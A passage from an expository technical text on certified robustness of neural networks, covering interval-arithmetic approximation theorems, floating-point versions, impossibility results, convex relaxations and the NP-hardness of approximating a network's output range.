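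Clipping works here because the correct value is 1 everywhere. It would also work for a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, apart from narrow transitions. Baader and colleagues apply this to a general f by cutting the function into thin horizontal slices.

### Building the network

Wang and colleagues follow the same plan with a different indicator. Suppose the domain is a box and the smallest value of f is 0. (A constant shift takes care of other minimum values, and for a domain of another shape one can extend f continuously to a surrounding box.) Let τ = δ/3 be the height of a slice. Slice number i contains the part of f between the heights iτ and (i + 1)τ:

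- fᵢ(x) = 0 where f(x) is at most iτ,
- fᵢ(x) = f(x) − iτ where f(x) is between iτ and (i + 1)τ,
- fᵢ(x) = τ where f(x) is above (i + 1)τ.

The slices add up to f. For example, if τ = 0.1 and f(x) = 0.37, slices 0, 1 and 2 contribute 0.1 each, slice 3 contributes 0.07, and the rest contribute nothing.

The next step is to lay a grid over the domain, with spacing η small enough that f changes by less than τ between any two points whose coordinates all differ by at most η. Such a spacing exists because f is continuous and the domain is closed and bounded. A grid box is any box whose corners are grid points, so it may consist of one cell or many.

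The indicators come from steepened activations. Suppose t is rescaled so that its limits are 0 and 1. Then for any small θ > 0 there is a number D such that t(z) > 1 − θ when z ≥ D and t(z) < θ when z ≤ −D. Multiplying the input by μ = 2D/η narrows the transition, so t(μz) is within θ of 1 for z ≥ η/2 and within θ of 0 for z ≤ −η/2. For the sigmoid with θ = 0.01, D is about 4.6, so a grid spacing of η = 0.1 requires μ = 92.

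Subtracting one steep step from another gives an approximate indicator of an interval [a, b] on one axis:

t(μ(x − a + η/2)) − t(μ(x − b − η/2)).

It is close to 1 between a and b and close to 0 at distances of η or more from the interval. At smaller distances outside the interval, it can take intermediate values.

For an m-dimensional grid box G, the network computes this difference for each coordinate, subtracts 1 − 2θ from each, and adds the m results. The sum is positive if the input lies in G. If the input is at least η outside G along some axis, that axis contributes nearly −1 and each of the others at most 2θ, so the sum is below −½ as long as θ is at most 1/(4m + 2). The network then adds η/2 to the sum and applies one more steep activation, which gives a number near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. The resulting network, N_G, uses 2m + 1 activations, two per coordinate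 and one at the end.

Interval arithmetic can lose precision when it subtracts the two steps for a coordinate, because both depend on the same input. On a long interval, the bounds on their difference can be as wide as [−1, 1]. But if the input box lies entirely inside G, or at least η away from it, the relevant steps are almost constant on the box, so the subtraction loses almost no precision. In all other cases, the final activation keeps the bounds of N_G within [0, 1].

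Baader and colleagues build their indicator by taking the smallest of 2m clipped ramps, two for each coordinate. They compare values in pairs, using a ReLU network that computes the smaller of two numbers but has imprecise interval bounds. The network's upper bound is at most the average of its two inputs' upper bounds, so a very negative ramp still lowers the result, but its effect halves with each comparison. They make the ramps steep enough to compensate. With two coordinates, for example, there are four ramps and two rounds of comparisons. Outside the neighbourhood of the grid box, one ramp is at most −7 and the others are at most 1, so the upper bound on the smallest is at most (−7 + 3)/4 = −1, which a final ReLU turns into 0. This indicator takes 10m − 3 ReLUs. The ReLU version by Wang and colleagues takes 4m + 2, because each squashed step consists of two ReLUs.

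To build the network Nᵢ for slice i, collect every grid box on which f is above (i + 1)τ throughout. Add up their indicators, subtract ½, and apply a steep activation. This last activation does the clipping, since it maps any sum close to 1 or larger to nearly 1, and any sum close to 0 to nearly 0. The complete network is

N(x) = τ · (N₀(x) + N₁(x) + … + N_K(x)),

where K is the number of the highest slice.

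### Why the error stays within δ

For any box B, let l and u again be the ends of f's range on B. The slices behave differently depending on their height.

If f is at least (i + 2)τ everywhere on B, slice i lies well below the range of f on B. The smallest grid box around B extends beyond it by less than η on each side, so f is above (i + 1)τ on that grid box. The grid box's indicator therefore belongs to the collection for slice i and has an interval close to [1, 1] on B. The other indicators can only increase the sum, so clipping the sum gives the slice an interval close to [1, 1].

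If f is at most (i − 1)τ everywhere on B, slice i lies well above the range of f on B. Every grid box in the slice's collection is then more than η away from B along some axis, because f cannot rise by two slice heights within a distance of η. All the indicators are therefore nearly 0 on B, and so is the clipped sum, provided that θ is at most one quarter divided by the number of grid boxes.

If a slice lies well between l and u, f is below the slice at one point of B and above it at another. The slice's true range is therefore the full [0, τ], so bounds of [0, 1] on Nᵢ, the widest possible, are still correct to within θ.

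This leaves only slices near l and near u. If l lies between pτ and (p + 1)τ, the uncertain slices at the lower end are p − 1, p and p + 1. Slices 0 to p − 2 together contribute about (p − 1)τ, and the three uncertain ones add between 0 and 3τ, so the lower end of N#(B) is between about (p − 1)τ and (p + 2)τ. The errors θ from all slices together can move it by at most τ. The lower end is therefore within 3τ = δ of l, and the same calculation applies at u. This bound does not depend on the number of cells in B or the number of slices between l and u. The indicators of Baader and colleagues are exactly 0 and 1 where needed, with no error θ, and slices of height δ/2 are enough for them.

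### The size of the construction

An axis with ten cells has eleven grid points, and any two of them can be the ends of an interval. This gives 11 × 10/2 = 55 intervals per axis and 55ᵐ grid boxes for m inputs.

| Inputs | Cells | Grid boxes | Activations in the indicators, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 165 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,025 | 15,125 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 166,375 | 1,164,625 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ |

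These counts assume that slices share indicators, which is possible because N_G does not depend on the slice. Ten cells per axis is a coarse grid, but on the unit box it is enough for a function with Lipschitz constant 1 if δ is slightly more than 0.3. Doubling the number of cells per axis, to allow for a δ half as large, raises the number of intervals per axis from 55 to 210, which for ten inputs multiplies the number of grid boxes by about 660,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, even two cells per axis would give 3³⁰⁷² grid boxes, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵.

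The weights grow too, though much more slowly for some activations. For two inputs and 3,025 grid boxes, θ can be at most 1/12,100. For the sigmoid, D must then be about 9.4, and the multiplier μ must be about 188 if the spacing is 0.1. For ten inputs, θ falls to about 10⁻¹⁸, but μ rises only to about 830.

This construction produces exponentially large networks, but a particular function may have a much smaller network with equally tight bounds. For instance, a single neuron can compute σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), and its interval bounds are exact. Baader and colleagues do not establish how large the networks have to be. Wang and colleagues show that no general method can build them efficiently, under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

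### Networks in floating-point arithmetic

Both proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, or floats, which have a fixed number of binary digits and a largest finite value. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why the earlier proofs do not apply to floats and prove a theorem that does.

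Rounding breaks the network that Baader and colleagues use to find the smaller of two numbers. Given the inputs 1 and 10⁻²⁰, the network computes 1 + 10⁻²⁰ and 1 − 10⁻²⁰, which both round to 1 in double precision, the usual 64-bit format. It then subtracts one from the other and returns 0 instead of 10⁻²⁰. Overflow is an obstacle for the construction by Wang and colleagues, which multiplies the output of some neurons by a large number that depends on δ and on the activation. If δ is small enough, that number or the product can exceed the largest finite float, and the computation continues with infinity.

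Hwang and colleagues avoid infinities in the intermediate layers and keep track of every rounding error. They work with the rounded function f̂, which takes a floating-point input x and returns the float closest to f(x). They prove that for any function f there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds, on every box of floats with coordinates between −1 and 1, are exactly the smallest and largest values of f̂ on that box. The network therefore also computes f̂ exactly at each of these inputs.

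The theorem covers correctly rounded versions of ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, ELU, Mish, softplus, sigmoid and tanh, and the standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats. Roughly, an activation qualifies if it can return both exactly 0 and some number of moderate size, its values on the two sides of some threshold are clearly separated, and it does not grow too steeply.

This conclusion is stronger than the one for real numbers because f does not have to be continuous and the error is zero instead of an arbitrarily small δ. The bounds can be exact because there are only finitely many floats between −1 and 1, and hence finitely many boxes. A real interval contains infinitely many points and boxes, and there are simple piecewise linear functions over the reals for which no network has exact interval bounds.

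The theorems for real numbers and for floats also cover different activations. With real numbers, a network whose activation is the identity, t(z) = z, can compute only weighted sums plus a constant. With floats, rounding makes addition and multiplication slightly nonlinear, and Hwang and colleagues show that this is enough for their theorem to hold even for the identity. Conversely, the theorem for real numbers covers a squashable function that is constant over all finite floats and rises only beyond them, but such a function is useless in floating-point arithmetic.

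Their interval arithmetic rounds each end to the nearest float, just as the network rounds its own results, so the bounds are sound for the outputs the floating-point network actually produces. Rounding the lower end down and the upper end up keeps the bounds sound for the same network in exact arithmetic.

Hwang and colleagues have implemented their construction in Python, but any construction that is exact for arbitrary functions needs very large networks. There are about 2.1 billion single-precision floats between −1 and 1, and an arbitrary function of one input can take an unrelated value at each of them. A network needs roughly that many single-precision weights to encode all those values, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ for a function of two inputs. Simpler functions may need far fewer weights.

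### Provably robust networks

The existence theorem implies that for every robust classifier there is a network that makes the same decisions and that interval arithmetic can prove robust. Wang and colleagues first derive this for two classes. Let f be a continuous function that assigns an input x to one class if f(x) is below 0.5 and to the other otherwise. Let M be a finite set of inputs, such as test images, and suppose that within distance r of each input in M, f keeps the same decision and never equals 0.5.

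The boxes of radius r around the inputs in M are closed and finite in number, so the distance between f and 0.5 has a smallest value κ > 0 on them. Let N be a δ-interval approximation of f with δ < κ. If f is below 0.5 on one of these boxes, its maximum there is at most 0.5 − κ, so the upper end of N's interval bounds is at most 0.5 − κ + δ, which is below 0.5. This proves that N classifies every input in the box as f does. If f is above 0.5 on the box, the same argument applies to the lower end.

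With more than two labels, interval arithmetic computes a separate interval for each score and does not record which score is higher at a given input. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate a modified classifier that keeps the highest score and sets the others to 0. This function can jump where two labels tie, so they assume that no ties occur. That assumption is unnecessary if each label's new score is the amount by which its original score exceeds the highest of the others, or 0 if it does not. These new scores are continuous, and only the winning label's is positive. If the correct label wins by at least κ throughout a box, and a network approximates the new scores with δ below κ/2, then the network's lower bound for the correct label is above κ/2 and its upper bounds for all other labels are below κ/2. In the earlier example, the ideal function scored the correct label at least 0.3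 above every other, so any δ below 0.15 is enough.

For floats, Hwang and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem without any condition on how far the correct label's score exceeds the others. For any robust classifier on floats between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions on M and that can be proved robust there with interval arithmetic.

Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks reach an accuracy of more than 99% on CIFAR-10, but the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. If a robust classifier with high accuracy exists at all, the existence theorems show that networks with tight interval bounds can express good classifiers, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the gap.

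Baader and colleagues also apply their theorem to trained networks. A trained network n′ is a continuous function, so it can serve as the target f. For a finite test set and a small enough δ, a second network n therefore exists that makes the same predictions, and interval arithmetic can certify n on every test input where a complete verifier could certify n′. They conclude that if training fails to find such an n, either the networks considered were too small or the optimizer was unsuccessful. They do not provide a training method, and their theorem does not limit the size of n.

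## Properties that interval bounds can prove for no network

The existence theorems allow an error δ, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. For some simple properties, any positive error is too large, and no ReLU network has interval bounds tight enough to prove them. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with only three data points.

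### Three points on a line

The points are −2, 0 and 2, and their labels are −1, +1 and −1. A network with a single output assigns the label +1 where its output is positive and −1 where it is negative. Boxes of radius r around the points are disjoint when r is below 1 and touch at −1 and 1 when r = 1. The property to prove is that, for every r below 1, the output has the correct sign throughout each box of radius r.

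A network with one hidden layer has this property:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network g computes 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. Interval arithmetic on [−r, r] gives [0, r] for each ReLU and therefore [1 − 2r, 1] for g, whereas the true range is [1 − r, 1]. The bounds therefore prove the label of the middle point only for r below ½. The bounds are exact around the outer points, where one of the ReLUs is zero.

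Mirman and colleagues show that for any finite set of labelled points on a line, there is a network of this kind that is robust up to a radius of half the smallest distance between points. But they prove that for the points −2, 0 and 2, no ReLU network has interval bounds that establish the correct signs at every radius below 1.

### Why every network fails

Suppose the interval bounds of some network N proved the property. Since the bounds are sound, N would be negative between −3 and −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative between 1 and 3. N is continuous, so N(−1) = N(1) = 0.

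The proof now uses a general theorem about ReLU networks. If a network gives the same output v at two inputs, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has interval bounds that contain v. Here, "strictly inside" means that along each coordinate, the inner interval contains neither endpoint of the outer one, unless the outer one is a single number. For N, this yields an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose bounds contain 0. Let r be the larger of |a| and |b|. The box [−r, r] contains [a, b], and enlarging a box never tightens its bounds, so the bounds on [−r, r] also contain 0. They therefore fail to prove the label of the middle point at radius r, which contradicts the assumption because r < 1.

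The network g shows where the inner box comes from. Its hidden layer turns x into the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). As x goes from −1 to 1, this pair moves along one axis from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then along the other to (1, 0). The output layer subtracts both numbers from 1, which gives 0 at (0, 1), at (1, 0) and at their midpoint, (½, ½). No input produces the midpoint, but for x in [−½, ½] interval arithmetic gives [0, ½] for both numbers, and the resulting box contains it.

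The general proof is by induction on the network's operations. If an operation gives the same output for two different inputs, it also gives that output for some input between them. If a sum is the same at two points, it is the same at their midpoint. If ReLU gives the same output for two different numbers, neither number is positive, and every number between them also gives 0.

A longer network N can be split into a first part N₁ and a second part N₂. If u and w are the two inputs with the same output v, then N₂ outputs v at both N₁(u) and N₁(w). By induction, some box M′ strictly inside the smallest box around these two points satisfies v ∈ N₂#(M′). A separate lemma, which Mirman and colleagues also prove by induction, gives a box M strictly inside the smallest box around u and w such that N₁#(M) contains M′. Interval arithmetic passes all of N₁#(M) to N₂, so the bounds of N on M contain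 v.

### Any one radius is possible

For a fixed radius below 1, two neurons are enough. Take a number s from 0 up to but not including 1, and let

g_s(x) = (1 − s) − ReLU(x − s) − ReLU(−x − s).

For s = 0 this is the network g. On [−s, s] both ReLUs are zero, so the bounds are exact. On a wider box [−r, r] each ReLU has the interval [0, r − s], and the lower bound on the output is 1 + s − 2r, which is positive when r is below (1 + s)/2. Around the outer points the bounds prove the correct sign for every r below 1. The network is therefore provably robust at every radius below 0.95 when s = 0.9 and below 0.995 when s = 0.99, but no choice of s covers all radii below 1.

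The existence theorems are consistent with this. Any continuous function with the correct signs is 0 at −1 and 1, so its smallest value on [−r, r] shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. For the target 1 − |x|, the distance from zero on the three boxes is at least 1 − r. Interval bounds on a δ-interval approximation are therefore guaranteed to prove the labels at every radius below 1 − δ. A small enough δ extends this guarantee to any given radius below 1, but no single positive δ covers all such radii.

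### Networks with one hidden layer

The second theorem of Mirman and colleagues concerns a fixed radius α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The data are the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or +1 at each point. For ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, interval bounds cannot prove all the labels at radius α for any ReLU network with one hidden layer.

For α = 0.5 that is nine points, from 2 to 18. A simplified count shows why they are too many. Between neighbouring points the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so somewhere in each gap the slope is at least 1 in size, and its sign alternates from gap to gap. Across the six gaps between 4 and 16, the slope therefore has to change by at least 2 five times, for a total of at least 10. With one hidden layer, the slope changes only where a ReLU switches on or off, and each ReLU is active everywhere on one side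 of its switching point. Every ReLU responsible for these changes is therefore active throughout the box around 2 or the box around 18. At one of these two points, the sizes of the active ReLUs' slopes must add up to at least 5.

Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the slopes, so slopes of opposite sign do not cancel. On a box of radius 0.5 around that point, the bounds therefore extend at least 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to either side of the output. The output is −1 at both 2 and 18, so the upper bound is at least 1.5 and the proof fails. The same calculation shows that even six points are too many, because the bounds around one of the end points then reach 0.

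A second hidden layer removes this limit. The function

φ(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − t))

rises from 0 at x = t to 1 at x = t + 1 and stays there. We can place one such step in each gap between the boxes, starting at t = 2.5, 4.5 and so on, and combine them as −1 + 2φ₁ − 2φ₂ + 2φ₃ − …. Like the network Q, each step contains x only once and so has exact bounds. On each box every step is constant, so the interval bounds of the whole network are exactly −1 or +1, for any number of points.

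The theorem also depends on the requirement that the outputs be exactly −1 and +1. If only their signs matter, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points at radius 0.5. An example for k points is the sum of the terms

(−10)ⁱ · ReLU(x − 2i + 1.5) for i = 1, …, k.

On the box around 2j, the ReLU with i = j has the interval [1, 2] and all later ones are zero. The earlier ones have much smaller weights and together cannot outweigh it, so the bounds have the correct sign. At the ninth point, the output's magnitude already exceeds a billion. The theorem therefore limits the number of points a one-hidden-layer network can handle when its outputs may not grow.

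### Does this explain the gap in practice?

Mirman and colleagues offer their results to explain why provably robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, at the time by about 35 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The abstract of a later version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), calls it a paradox that every dataset can have a robust classifier, yet for some simple datasets interval analysis cannot prove any classifier robust.

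The three-point theorem is weak evidence for the claim about practice. It covers all radii up to the point where boxes with different labels touch, whereas benchmarks test one fixed radius, such as 8/255. It also sets no minimum on how much of the radius is lost, and the two-neuron network with s = 0.99 loses only the last half per cent. Explaining a gap of 35 percentage points would require showing that networks with nearly exact bounds are too large for practical use or too hard to find. The theorem on one hidden layer does quantify the loss, but image classifiers have many layers.

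A small change to the verifier or the network avoids the limit set by the three-point theorem. If we split [−r, r] at 0 and bound g on each half separately, one ReLU is zero on each half and the bounds are [1 − r, 1]. Two runs of interval arithmetic therefore prove the middle label at every radius below 1. If the activation function is the absolute value, 1 − |x| needs only one activation, and its bounds are exact without splitting. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover such activations, which fall and then rise. But they report that in preliminary experiments these activations made neither training nor proving easier. They think this suggests that more general theorems exist, but it may equally mean that the practical obstacle is something other than the limits these theorems describe.

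In another kind of network, each neuron computes the maximum-norm distance between its input and a stored vector, so its output cannot change by more than the input does. appliedAI's review *Boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* contrasts such networks with the result of Mirman and colleagues. If the data are suitably separated, a shallow network of this kind with as many neurons as data points can reach 100% robust accuracy. For the three points, the function 1 − |x| is again enough, since |x| is the distance from 0.

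Evidence from training also counts against the explanation. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, report that training with interval bounds consistently gives better results than training with more precise ones. If the looseness of intervals were the main cause, training with the tighter methods that can prove the three-point property should give better networks. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite work by Jovanović and colleagues that attributes the result to tighter methods producing training objectives that are harder to optimise.

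Part of the gap may come from the data. If two images with different labels are so close that their boxes overlap, no classifier can be robust at both, so a better verifier cannot help. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* derives limits on certified accuracy from this kind of uncertainty. It builds on the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a given distribution of data.

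### Which functions can have exact bounds

The three-point theorem addresses one case of the wider question of which functions have a formula whose computed bounds equal the true range on every box. The question is older than neural networks. *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* looks for the simplest polynomial for which interval arithmetic overestimates the range no matter how the formula is rewritten.

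Baader, Müller and colleagues study the question for ReLU networks and continuous piecewise linear functions, which have finitely many linear pieces. These are the functions that ReLU networks can compute exactly.

A piecewise linear function of one input has a ReLU network with exact interval bounds if and only if it never changes direction. A function that only rises is a constant plus a sum of suitably scaled steps like φ. Each step has exact bounds, and on any interval all steps are smallest at the left end and largest at the right end, so their sum has exact bounds too. A function that changes direction takes some value v at two inputs but stays strictly above v, or strictly below it, everywhere between them. By the theorem on equal outputs, every network for this function has bounds that contain v on some interval strictly between the two inputs, although the function never equals v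 there.

Tighter methods keep some of the relation between a neuron's output and its input. A relaxation replaces the exact relation with a larger but simpler set. The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex one that treats each ReLU separately. When the input z of a ReLU ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, it allows every output y with

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For g on [−r, r], the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x) above by (x + r)/2 and ReLU(−x) above by (r − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, leaving r, so the lower bound on g is exactly 1 − r. The relaxation therefore proves the three-point property at every radius below 1.

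The triangle relaxation also gives exact bounds for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, written as a linear function plus ReLUs with positive weights. Each kink can come from a ReLU that is active on its right or on its left, so a function with n kinks has 2ⁿ such networks, and the triangle's bounds are exact for all of them. DeepPoly needs less computation because it keeps only one linear lower bound per ReLU. If that bound is always 0, the result is generally inexact unless the network's linear function is constant, and in most of the 2ⁿ networks it is not.

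With two inputs, no relaxation that treats neurons separately can give exact bounds on all boxes for a ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. One such network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output instead of 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on all boxes under these relaxations either. This is surprising because the function never decreases in x or y, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range.

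The table shows whether every function in each class has a ReLU network with exact bounds on all boxes. The last row covers relaxations that treat all neurons in a layer jointly.

| Method | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | Larger of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
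| Joint relaxation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Treating neurons jointly

A joint, or multi-neuron, relaxation bounds several neurons of a layer together. The tightest convex relaxation of this kind uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of values the layer can produce. For y + ReLU(x − y), this is the hull of all triples (x, y, ReLU(x − y)). The output is a linear function of the triple, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on its convex hull, so the bounds are exact on every box. The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer.

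In deeper networks the argument breaks down, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show. In one of their examples, x lies in [−1, 1] and the first layer computes the pair (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)). As x increases, the pair moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another to (2, 1). For any T > 0, the later layers compute

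2T·|u₁ − 1| + 2T·|u₂ − ½|

from the pair (u₁, u₂). The true minimum over the path is T. But the midpoint of (0, 0) and (2, 1) is (1, ½), where the expression is 0, and every convex set that contains the path contains this midpoint. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, which is too low by at least T. The cause is the same as with (½, ½) in the network g, since the relaxation includes a combination of values that no input produces.

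Treating several layers together does not solve the problem in general. Mao, Zhang and Vechev insert layers that copy their inputs between the two critical parts of the network. If a relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, however close to 100%, enough of these extra layers will keep it from ever covering both parts at once. They call the result a universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh.

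They also prove a positive result. For any ReLU network and any one input region bounded by flat faces, such as a box, there is a network that computes the same function on that region and for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction clips the output to its true minimum and maximum, so one must know the exact range beforehand. Mao, Zhang and Vechev contrast this with the failure of single-neuron relaxations on the larger of two numbers, but that failure concerns exactness on all boxes at once. For a single box, plain intervals can do the same. On the unit square, the network

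1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y + ReLU(x − y)))

computes the larger of x and y, and its interval bounds are exactly [0, 1]. On the smaller box [0, ½] × [0, ½] its bounds are still [0, 1], although the true range is [0, ½].

The advantage of joint relaxations is therefore that they are exact on all boxes for functions such as the larger of two numbers, even when the range is not known in advance. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest also using them in training, but have not yet developed a practical method.

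## Why the range is hard to compute, even approximately

Interval arithmetic is fast but can give loose bounds. Slower methods can find the exact smallest and largest outputs of a ReLU network, but every known one takes exponential time on some networks, and a polynomial-time method would imply that P = NP. This remains true even if the answers may be wrong by almost half of the output scale.

### The exact range

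Researchers usually study the exact problem as a question of reachability. Given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces an allowed output. Deciding whether the output reaches 0.7 somewhere on a box is a special case. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agree with the claim but correct errors in both halves of the proof.

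To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a suitable input and running the network on it. But a certificate has to be short, and they gave no limit on the number of digits such an input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. If one exists, there is also one with a reasonable number of digits. The same idea gives an exact algorithm that solves one linear program for each pattern. A network with 20 ReLUs has at most 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, and each additional ReLU doubles this maximum.

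The proof of NP-hardness starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as

(X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₄)

is true under some assignment. Each bracket is a clause, and each clause contains three literals, which are variables or negated variables. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The difficulty is that an input can also be 0.3, and such values must not make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable.

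Katz and colleagues tried to exclude values of x in [0, 1] that are more than ε from both 0 and 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and ε. But for any ε up to ½, the expression lies in that range for every x in [0, 1], so the test excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals |x − ½| and, on [0, 1], reaches ½ only at 0 and 1.

Their simplest network has a single hidden layer. For a formula with m variables and k clauses it computes

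y(x) = |x₁ − ½| + … + |x_m − ½| − ReLU(1 − s₁) − … − ReLU(1 − s_k).

Here sⱼ is the sum of the three literals in clause j, where Xᵢ counts as xᵢ and its negation as 1 − xᵢ. On the unit cube [0,1]ᵐ, the absolute values add up to at most m/2, with equality only at the corners. At a corner, sⱼ is the number of true literals in clause j, so the subtracted terms are all zero exactly when every clause is true. The maximum of y is therefore m/2 if the formula is satisfiable and smaller if it is not. An algorithm that computed this maximum exactly in polynomial time could also decide 3SAT in polynomial time.

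Sälzer and Lange also show that reachability remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one positive and zero. They first announced the results on one-layer networks and simple weights in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Finding the minimum of the quartic polynomial that encodes the splitting of stones into equal piles is also NP-hard, so the difficulty is not specific to networks.

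### Why an estimate might have been easier

Finding an exact maximum can be hard merely because small differences matter. We can calculate how small they are for the network y.

Suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable and that each clause contains three different variables. Take any x in the unit cube, round each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let dᵢ be the distance that xᵢ moves. Then |xᵢ − ½| = ½ − dᵢ. The rounded point makes some clause false. At x, the three literals of that clause are equal to the distances of their variables, say d₁, d₂ and d₃, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃. In total,

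y(x) ≤ m/2 − (d₁ + … + d_m) − (1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃) ≤ m/2 − 1.

The maximum of y is therefore either m/2 or at most m/2 − 1. At the centre of the cube, y is 0, so for a satisfiable formula with 100 variables the range is at least 50 long. Telling the two cases apart requires estimating the maximum with an error below ½, which is at most one per cent of that length. The argument does not show that estimates are hard to compute when they may be off by five per cent.

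Wang and colleagues point out that many NP-hard optimisation problems have fast approximation algorithms. One example is finding the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values makes it false. A random assignment therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so the best assignment satisfies between 7/8 and all of them. The answer 15/16 is thus never wrong by more than 1/16 and requires no computation, although the exact share is NP-hard to compute. If a network's range could be approximated this way, rough bounds would be easy to compute.

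### The dichotomy

Let N be a network that maps [0,1]ᵐ into [0, 1], with smallest output l and largest output u. A δ-range approximation of N consists of two numbers a ≤ b in [0, 1] such that a is within δ of l and b is within δ of u. This is a much weaker requirement than δ-interval approximation because it concerns only one box, the whole domain, and allows any method of finding a and b. The numbers also need not be sound bounds, since a may lie above l and b below u.

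Wang and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard and coNP-hard for any error δ below ½, whichever squashable activation the network uses. For example, a polynomial-time method with a guaranteed error of 0.49 could be used to decide 3SAT in polynomial time. If δ is at least ½, the task is trivial, because a = b = ½ is a correct answer for every network.

The threshold of ½ is for outputs between 0 and 1, so for outputs between 0 and 100 it would be 50. The size of the input box does not matter, because if a box has sides of length w and its lowest corner at p, the network N((x − p)/w) takes the same values on this box as N takes on the unit cube. For a robustness box of width 16/255, this rescaling multiplies the first-layer weights by about 16.

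### From a formula to a network

The proof by Wang and colleagues turns a 3SAT formula with m variables and k clauses into a network with m inputs. It uses three gadgets, each a shifted and stretched copy of the activation function that is steep enough to work as a switch.

| Gadget | Low input | Output | High input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, for a literal | at most 0.6 | −0.2 to −0.1 | at least 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
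| t₂, for a clause | at most 0 | −1 or less | at least 0.1 | 1/(2k) to 1/k |
| t₃, for the formula | at most 0 | at least 0, below ½ − δ | at least 0.5 | above ½ + δ, at most 1 |

The gadgets never decrease, so for an input between the two thresholds the output lies between the two levels.

The network applies t₁ to each literal, adds the three results for each clause, and applies t₂ to each sum. It then adds the outputs for all k clauses and applies t₃ to the result. This takes 4k + 1 gadgets.

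If an assignment satisfies the formula and the network receives the corresponding zeros and ones, every clause has a literal equal to 1, for which t₁ returns at least 0.5. The other two literals contribute at least −0.2 each, so the sum is at least 0.1 and t₂ returns at least 1/(2k). The values for the k clauses add up to at least ½, so t₃ returns more than ½ + δ.

For the converse, suppose the output exceeds ½ − δ at some input z, which may have fractional coordinates. Then the sum over the clauses must be above 0. If any clause contributed −1 or less, the other k − 1 clauses could add at most (k − 1)/k, and the sum would be negative. Every clause therefore contributes more than −1, so its three t₁ values sum to more than 0. At least one of its literals must then be above 0.6, since otherwise each t₁ value would be at most −0.1. Set each variable to true if its coordinate of z is at least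 0.6, and to false otherwise. A plain literal above 0.6 becomes true. If a negated literal 1 − zᵢ is above 0.6, then zᵢ is below 0.4, so the variable is false and the literal is true. Each clause therefore has a true literal, and the assignment satisfies every clause.

The largest output is therefore above ½ + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most ½ − δ if it is not. An estimate within δ of this maximum is above ½ in the first case and at most ½ in the second, so comparing the estimate with ½ shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

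This gap depends on the large negative value in t₂. When the goal is to satisfy the largest share of clauses, an assignment that fails one clause in a thousand scores almost as well as a perfect one, so a rough answer is easy to find. In the network, one failed clause cancels the contributions of all the others.

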